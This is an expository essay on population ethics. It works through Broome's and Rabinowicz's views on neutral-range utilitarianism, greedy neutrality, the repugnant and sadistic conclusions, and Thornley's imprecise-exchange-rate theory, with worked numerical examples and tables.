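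Broome objects that a bad change and a neutral change should together be bad. Here they are not, and he calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it swallows up the bad change. It can swallow up good changes too. Suppose Adam is at 3 and Eve at 1, and we raise Eve to 2 while adding Cain at 1. The total goes from 4 − 2w to 6 − 3w, which is again a difference of 2 − w, so the new world is not better even though Eve has gained and nobody has lost.

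The formula also gives the size of the loss or gain that an addition can cancel. With a range from 0 to 4, adding one person at level 3 can cancel a loss of up to 3 units or a gain of up to 1. Both limits grow in proportion to the number of people added, so adding enough people can cancel very large losses.

In Rabinowicz's larger example, Adam starts at 30 and Eve at 40. Both fall to 3, and a hundred new people are added at 3. With w = 1, the original world has a value of 68 and the new one 204. With w = 3, the values are 64 and 0. The two worlds are on a par, although Adam and Eve have lost nearly everything that made their lives good.

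Rabinowicz notes that the argument without the formula is weaker here. It requires the new world to be better than one in which Adam and Eve keep 30 and 40 and the hundred newcomers live at 1. The newcomers gain 200 units in total and the couple lose 64, but each newcomer gains only 2, while Adam loses 27 and Eve 37. Someone who gives extra weight to large individual losses could reject this step. That would block the derivation in this example, but not in the smaller one, where Cain gains more than Eve loses.

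### Neutral and strongly neutral changes

Rabinowicz accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that this is a fault. He thinks the objection relies on an ambiguity in "neutral". If a neutral change leaves the value of the world unchanged, then combining it with a bad change should normally make things worse. But adding Cain produces a world that is incommensurate with the original, not equally good. We have no reason to expect such a change to have no effect on the comparison when it is combined with another.

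He makes this precise with two definitions. A change is neutral if it never makes a world better or worse. It is *strongly* neutral if it also preserves comparisons with other worlds, so that if one world is better than, worse than or as good as a second, the same relation holds after we make the change to the first. Adding Cain to D at level 3 gives us C. D is worse than A, so if this addition were strongly neutral, C would be worse than A too. But C is not worse than A, so the addition, though neutral, is not strongly neutral.

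Strong neutrality cannot be greedy, but no one could accept it for several levels. Every world is exactly as good as itself, so a strongly neutral addition would have to leave the world exactly as good as before. The argument about three worlds has already ruled out this equality reading of neutrality.

The weaker requirement that a neutral addition never cancels a gain or loss to other people also fails. If we raise Eve from 4 to 4.1 and add Cain at 1, the result would have to be better than A. If we instead lower Eve to 3.9 and add Cain at 3, the result would have to be worse than A. The first world would then be better than the second, although both contain the same three people and Cain gains ten times as much in the second as Eve loses. This would hold however small Eve's loss was. If there are several neutral levels and Cain's wellbeing matters at all once he exists, neutrality has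 to be greedy.

This supports Rabinowicz's claim that greediness does not refute the intuition as Broome first stated it. But Broome also says that the intuition was attractive because adding a person seemed not to have "a value that counts against other values", and Rabinowicz's version gives that up. A couple can still think that having a child would not in itself make the world better or worse. But economists who leave future descendants out of their estimates of road safety assume more than this. They assume that if the descendants' lives are neutral, they can count only the benefits to existing people. If neutrality is greedy, that is a mistake, because adding the descendants may prevent those benefits from making the world better overall.

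### Is global warming bad?

Broome considers what this implies for global warming, which will kill many people, make many others worse off, and change who comes into existence. If it adds enough people at neutral levels, the world with global warming may be incommensurate with the world without it, in which case it would be false that global warming makes the world worse. Broome finds this incredible. As he pointed out to Rabinowicz, the actual case is more complicated than the example of Adam and Eve, because global warming will also prevent some people from existing. It would take a further argument to show that all these effects together produce incommensurateness.

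Rabinowicz replies that Broome's own theory has the same problem. Suppose the neutral level is vague, with both 1 and 3 as candidates. In the example with a hundred newcomers, the new world is then better if the level is 1 (204 against 68) and worse if it is 3 (0 against 64), so it is indeterminate whether the change is bad. Broome accepts that vagueness is as greedy as incommensurateness, and Qizilbash (2007), in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness*, argues that Broome's worries about parity also arise for Broome's own view.

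Broome can answer part of this. He does not offer the vague level as an interpretation of neutrality, so he never has to say that something neutral has swallowed up a loss. On his theory, adding a person at a level that might be neutral may well have positive or negative value, so it would be unsurprising if that value sometimes outweighed other things. The comparison therefore answers his complaint about global warming, since anyone certain that global warming is bad will be unhappy with both theories, but not his complaint that greedy neutrality is not what we had in mind.

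They may be less unhappy with Broome's theory. If two worlds are incommensurate, it is false that either is worse, whereas on Broome's theory the claim that global warming makes the world worse may be neither true nor false. This is probably little comfort to someone who has to decide what to do. Broome himself says that the difference matters little in practice, because if two options are incommensurate, it is false that we ought to choose one over the other, and if it is vague which is better, we cannot say whether we ought to. Either way, we can't settle the choice by asking which option is better.

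## Does the neutral range give acceptable verdicts on large populations?

Neutral-range utilitarianism compares worlds of any size, so we can test it on worlds with very different numbers of people. Two such comparisons are difficult for many theories of population, and a theory with a single neutral level gets at least one of them wrong.

### The dilemma for a single level

Suppose the one neutral level is 0, where a life is exactly as good for the person as never existing. The value of a world is then its total wellbeing. Ten people at level 100 have a total of 1,000, while 1,001 people at level 1 have a total of 1,001, so the second world is better. This is an example of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

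A higher neutral level avoids this. If it is 4, each life at level 1 counts as −3, and adding more of them makes the world worse. But a life at level 2 counts as −2, although it is good for the person who lives it. Adding eight such lives lowers the value of the world by 16, whereas adding one life at −10 lowers it by 14, so it would be better to add one person who suffers than eight people whose lives are worth living. This is the sadistic conclusion, an objection due to Gustaf Arrhenius. Any neutral level above 0 leads to it, because some good lives will fall below that level.

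Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adds that a trivial change can move a life across a single critical level, wherever that level is set. Two lives might differ only in that one has a gumdrop's worth less pleasure and a hangnail's worth more pain. Yet enough lives of the better kind would be better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the worse kind would be worse than any population of awful lives. Making the level vague, as Broome does, doesn't remove this result, because every sharpening has some such pair of lives. It is therefore determinate that a pair exists, even if it is indeterminate which pair it is.

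### What a range changes

With a neutral range from 0 to 4, we can compare two worlds by checking only the ends of the range. The difference between their sums changes at a constant rate as w rises from 0 to 4, so a world with the larger sum at both ends also has the larger sum everywhere in between.

| First population | Second population | Sums at w = 0 | Sums at w = 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
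| 1 person at −10 | 8 people at 2 | −10 and 16 | −14 and −16 | incommensurate |
| 10 people at 100 | 1,001 people at 1 | 1,000 and 1,001 | 960 and −3,003 | incommensurate |
| 10 people at 100 | 961 people at 5 | 1,000 and 4,805 | 960 and 961 | second is better |
| 10 people at 100 and 961 at 3 | nobody | 3,883 and 0 | −1 and 0 | incommensurate |

The first row shows that the range avoids the sadistic conclusion, since adding the bad life is no longer better. But most people will want to say that adding it is worse, which the theory does not allow. For any population of terrible lives, however bad, there is a large enough population of modestly good lives that is not better. Rabinowicz calls this the weak sadistic conclusion in *Getting Personal* (2022), a chapter that appeared earlier as a preprint in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 2* (Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen 2020).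 He thinks it might be reason enough to look for another theory. Broome's view has a similar problem, because it leaves indeterminate which addition is better.

The range also blocks the repugnant conclusion. No number of people at level 1 would be better than ten people at 100, although 1,001 of them would not be worse either. Rabinowicz finds this hard to accept, but less outrageous than the repugnant conclusion. The 961 people at level 5 are better than the ten, and whether that is acceptable depends on how good a life at 5 is. If the top of the range were raised to 20, only larger numbers of better lives could outweigh the ten, but more pairs of worlds would be incommensurate.

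Some people would remove the upper limit of the range. Richard Yetter Chappell objects that neutrality without an upper limit cannot rank a utopia above a barren rock, since no life would be good enough to improve on an empty world. A range that stops at 4 avoids the simplest form of this objection, because a utopia of ten people at 100 has a positive sum at every w, while an empty world always has a sum of 0. But if we add 961 people at level 3 to the utopia, the result is no longer better than the barren rock (last row of the table), even though every life in it is worth living.

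### Neutral for the world and for the person

These verdicts are troubling partly because lives in the neutral range are supposed to be good for the people who live them. At the end of his 2009 paper, Rabinowicz suggested that the neutral range coincides with the personal neutral range. If it does, lives in the range would not be good for the people who live them.

Rabinowicz later applied the fitting-attitudes analysis to what is good for a person, to explain how a life could be neither better nor worse for that person than never existing. One thing is better for Cain than another if anyone who cares for him ought to prefer it for his sake. A life at level 2 is on a par with non-existence if people who care for Cain are permitted either to prefer that he lives it or to prefer that he never exists. A life at level 3 can also be on a par with non-existence, even though those who care for him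 ought to prefer that he lives at 3 rather than at 2.

On this view, no level in the range is exactly as good for the person as never existing, so the wellbeing scale no longer has a natural zero. We can still label the levels in the range from 0 to 4. Someone who treats a life at level w as equal to non-existence adds up how far each life lies above or below w, so the arithmetic is the same as before. But lives above 4 are now good, lives below 0 are bad, and lives in between are neither.

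This removes the weak sadistic conclusion. At every w in the range, good lives have positive value and bad lives have negative value, so any population of good lives is better than any population of bad lives. One person at −10 is still incommensurate with eight people at 2, as Rabinowicz acknowledged in a note, but the eight lives no longer count as good.

The repugnant conclusion comes back, because enough good lives can now outweigh anything. Rabinowicz argued in 2009 that it was no longer so repugnant. Lives at level 5 are barely good, but the whole neutral range separates them from lives that are bad. In ordinary total utilitarianism, a life barely worth living is only slightly better than one worth not living. Parfit imagined a drab existence of muzak and potatoes, and Rabinowicz thinks such lives plausibly fall within the neutral range, not above it.

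The new reading also brings personal and impersonal value closer together. If a life at 3 is not better for Cain than never existing, the principle of personal good no longer has to be restricted to worlds containing the same people. But greediness becomes harder to accept, because when Cain's existence cancels a loss to Eve, his life is not even good for him. Rabinowicz grants this, but is inclined to accept greediness as part of believing in a neutral range.

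### Can a life be exactly as good as never existing?

Rabinowicz had more serious second thoughts about the gap between good lives and bad ones. The gap exists only if we can place all lives in a single order from worse to better, and he came to doubt that we can. One life may be better in some respects and worse in others, and people who care for a person can permissibly weigh those respects differently. Lives can therefore be incommensurate with each other, as well as with non-existence.

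This allows for what he calls a strictly neutral life, one exactly as good for the person as never existing. A life spent entirely in a coma might be an example. Such a life cannot be placed in a single order with the lives from 0 to 4. This is because any life better than it is better than non-existence, and so is good, whereas a life in the neutral range can be improved and still be neutral.

Suppose the person in the coma also has a short period of consciousness in which she feels a moderate pleasure. Her life is then slightly better than non-existence, so it is good. If she instead feels a moderate pain, her life is bad. These two lives are very similar, and no neutral range separates them. Suppose the first is worth 0.1 on every permissible scale and the second −0.1. Then 10,001 people with the first kind of life, whose total is 1,000.1, are better than ten people whose lives are worth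 100 each on every scale, whose total is 1,000. The neutral range therefore does not make the repugnant conclusion any less repugnant in this case.

Johan Gustafsson, who defends a similar theory, tries to exclude strictly neutral lives. In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* (2019), he adds "undistinguished" to the usual categories of good, bad and neutral. Anything better than a neutral thing is good, and anything worse than it is bad. Something incommensurate with a neutral thing is therefore neither good, bad nor neutral, and he calls it undistinguished. Lives in the personal neutral range are undistinguished in this sense. According to Rabinowicz, Gustafsson rejected the coma as an example of a neutral life in an early draft of the paper, because someone who is never conscious is not a person. Rabinowicz replies that a person could have had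 such a life, even if she would not have been a person while living it.

Even if correct, Gustafsson's point about personhood would not settle the matter, because the repugnant conclusion requires only the two similar lives that contain a little pleasure or pain, and someone is conscious in both. Rabinowicz notes that lives close to strict neutrality are enough to cause the problem. He does not claim to have shown that such lives are possible, and says that defenders of neutral-range utilitarianism might deny that they are.

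Rabinowicz takes a firmer line in his other 2022 paper, *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives*. Its abstract states that barely good lives must be significantly better than bad ones, because a theory that allows lives incommensurate with non-existence has no room for strictly neutral lives. On this view, the Repugnant Conclusion is considerably less repugnant, as he had thought in 2009. However, the abstract in Lund University's repository seems to join two drafts, since a later sentence describes the barely good lives as very close to being bad.

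The same abstract describes a different problem, which arises even if all lives fall into a single order. Our population of 1,001 people at level 1 is neither better nor worse than the ten people at 100. The 1,001 people at least had good lives when 0 marked the point at which life becomes worth living, but on the personal reading none of their lives is good and all are close to being bad. For any population, however wonderful, there is a population of lives like these that is not worse. Rabinowicz calls this a repugnant conclusion that is harder to come to terms with.

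### Giving up the sums

Rabinowicz suggests that someone could reject neutral-range utilitarianism and still keep the intuition of neutrality. She could give up the formula that adds lives together but still believe that adding a life that is neutral for the person is neutral for the world. He thinks she could also keep the unrestricted principle of personal good.

But that principle can lead back to the repugnant conclusion without the formula, as in Parfit's mere addition paradox. Suppose ten people have lives worth 100 each, and we add 10,000 people who are in a coma except for a brief pleasure, with lives worth 0.1 each. If those lives are good, the unrestricted principle implies that adding them makes the world better, because it is better for them and no worse for anyone else. Now suppose that all 10,010 people have lives worth 0.2 instead. Total wellbeing rises from 2,000 to 2,002,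 and everyone is equally well off. If this is a further improvement, then a world where everyone is barely better off than if they had never lived is better than the original one.

She could resist the second step by giving extra weight to the losses of the original ten people, who each lose nearly everything. So the personal version of the intuition can survive, but it needs a different account of how to compare gains and losses within a fixed population, and Rabinowicz does not give one.

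Broome (2022) replied to Rabinowicz in *Loosening the Betterness Ordering of Lives*. As Thornley reports, Broome accepts that some pairs of lives are indeterminately related, and treats the repugnance that comes with strictly neutral lives as an objection to any theory that allows such lives. In a comment that Rabinowicz quotes, Broome observed that the trouble arises whenever two very similar lives fall on opposite sides of non-existence. Loosening the ordering of lives does little to help with this, and it makes such pairs possible in a theory whose neutral range was meant to exclude them.

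### Blank lives

One way to exclude them is to say that a moment of pleasure or pain is not enough to take an otherwise empty life out of the neutral range. Thornley argues that this leads to something worse. He considers blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad, such as a life spent entirely in dreamless sleep. If such lives are in the neutral range, they can cancel gains and losses like any other neutral lives.

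Suppose a blank life is at level 0. One world has ten people at 100 and 501 people with blank lives, and a second has ten people at −100. At w = 0, the first world totals 1,000 and the second −1,000. At w = 4, the ten good lives count for 960 and the blank lives for −2,004, so the first world totals −1,044 and the second −1,040. The first world is therefore not better, although nobody in it suffers and everyone in the second has an awful life.

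Moving the neutral range does not solve the problem. The range covers more than one level, and we can lengthen a period of happiness or suffering in an otherwise blank life by steps as small as we like. So if all lives fall into a single order, the range must include some life containing only happiness or only suffering. Suppose a life at level 1 contains a little happiness and nothing bad. Adding 667 of these lives to the ten people at 100 gives a sum of −1,041 at w = 4, which is again below the −1,040 for the ten people at −100. If a life containing only suffering is in the range, adding enough such lives to the ten people at −100 gives a population that is not worse than the ten people at 100.

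Thornley finds another odd result at the upper edge of the range. One person at level 4.01 is not worse than a population at 3.99, however large, because at w = 4 her life has a small positive value and each of theirs has a negative one. This might be tolerable if the lives mixed good and bad. But if they contain only happiness, the larger population can have vastly more of it and still not be better.

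Rabinowicz's defence of greediness also applies to blank lives, but the defence makes it no easier to believe that people who sleep through their whole lives could stop a wonderful world from being better than a terrible one.

### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley proposes that incommensurateness comes from the lack of a precise exchange rate between good and bad things. For example, if a child must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly, the trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and removing one pea need not change that.

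In a simple version of the theory, wellbeing depends only on happiness and suffering. If happiness has weight r and suffering has weight 1 − r, a life with happiness h and suffering s is worth rh − (1 − r)s. Several values of r are admissible, say those from 0.4 to 0.6. One life or population is better than another if it does at least as well on every admissible value of r and better on some. The theory subtracts nothing from a population's value for each person in it.

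| Life | Happiness | Suffering | Value at r = 0.4 | Value at r = 0.6 | Adding it makes the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | equally good |
| Brief pleasure | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | better |
| Turbulent | 8 | 7 | −1 | 2 | incommensurate |

Blank lives now add nothing. They also cancel nothing, because a life must contain something good to cancel a loss and something bad to cancel a gain. The theory also allows two worlds with the same number of people to be incommensurate. This is impossible in neutral-range utilitarianism when all lives fall into a single order, because w cancels out. For example, a life with happiness 4 and suffering 1 is worth more at r = 0.4 than a life with happiness 10 and suffering 6 (1 against 0.4), but less at r = 0.6 (2 against 3.6). Thornley sees this as adding detail to Rabinowicz's suggestion that people may weigh the dimensions of a life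 differently.

The table also illustrates one of Rabinowicz's more surprising results, that a good life need not be better than a neutral one. The life with a brief pleasure is good and the turbulent life is neutral, yet the turbulent life is worth more at r = 0.6.

On this theory, a version of the intuition of neutrality still holds for lives that mix good and bad, as most human lives do. If Cain's happiness and suffering are closely enough balanced, adding him makes the world neither better nor worse, and the same is true if his life is slightly happier. The theory also handles the case of Nebel's lizard, whose two minutes of mild pleasure are enough to make its life good on Thornley's view.

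For the same reason, the theory implies the repugnant conclusion in its original form. If no one suffers, a population of ten people with 100 units of happiness each is worse than one of 1,001 people with one unit each, whatever weight we use. The same is true of still smaller pleasures if there are enough people. Thornley accepts this as preferable to letting such lives cancel the value of a wonderful world. He thinks we recoil from it partly because we picture a life of muzak and potatoes, which would bore any ordinary person, and boredom is bad. He thinks we should instead imagine dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure at the end. That makes it easier to believe that such a life is slightly better than nothing, but someone could accept this and still deny that enough of these lives would be better than ten excellent ones.
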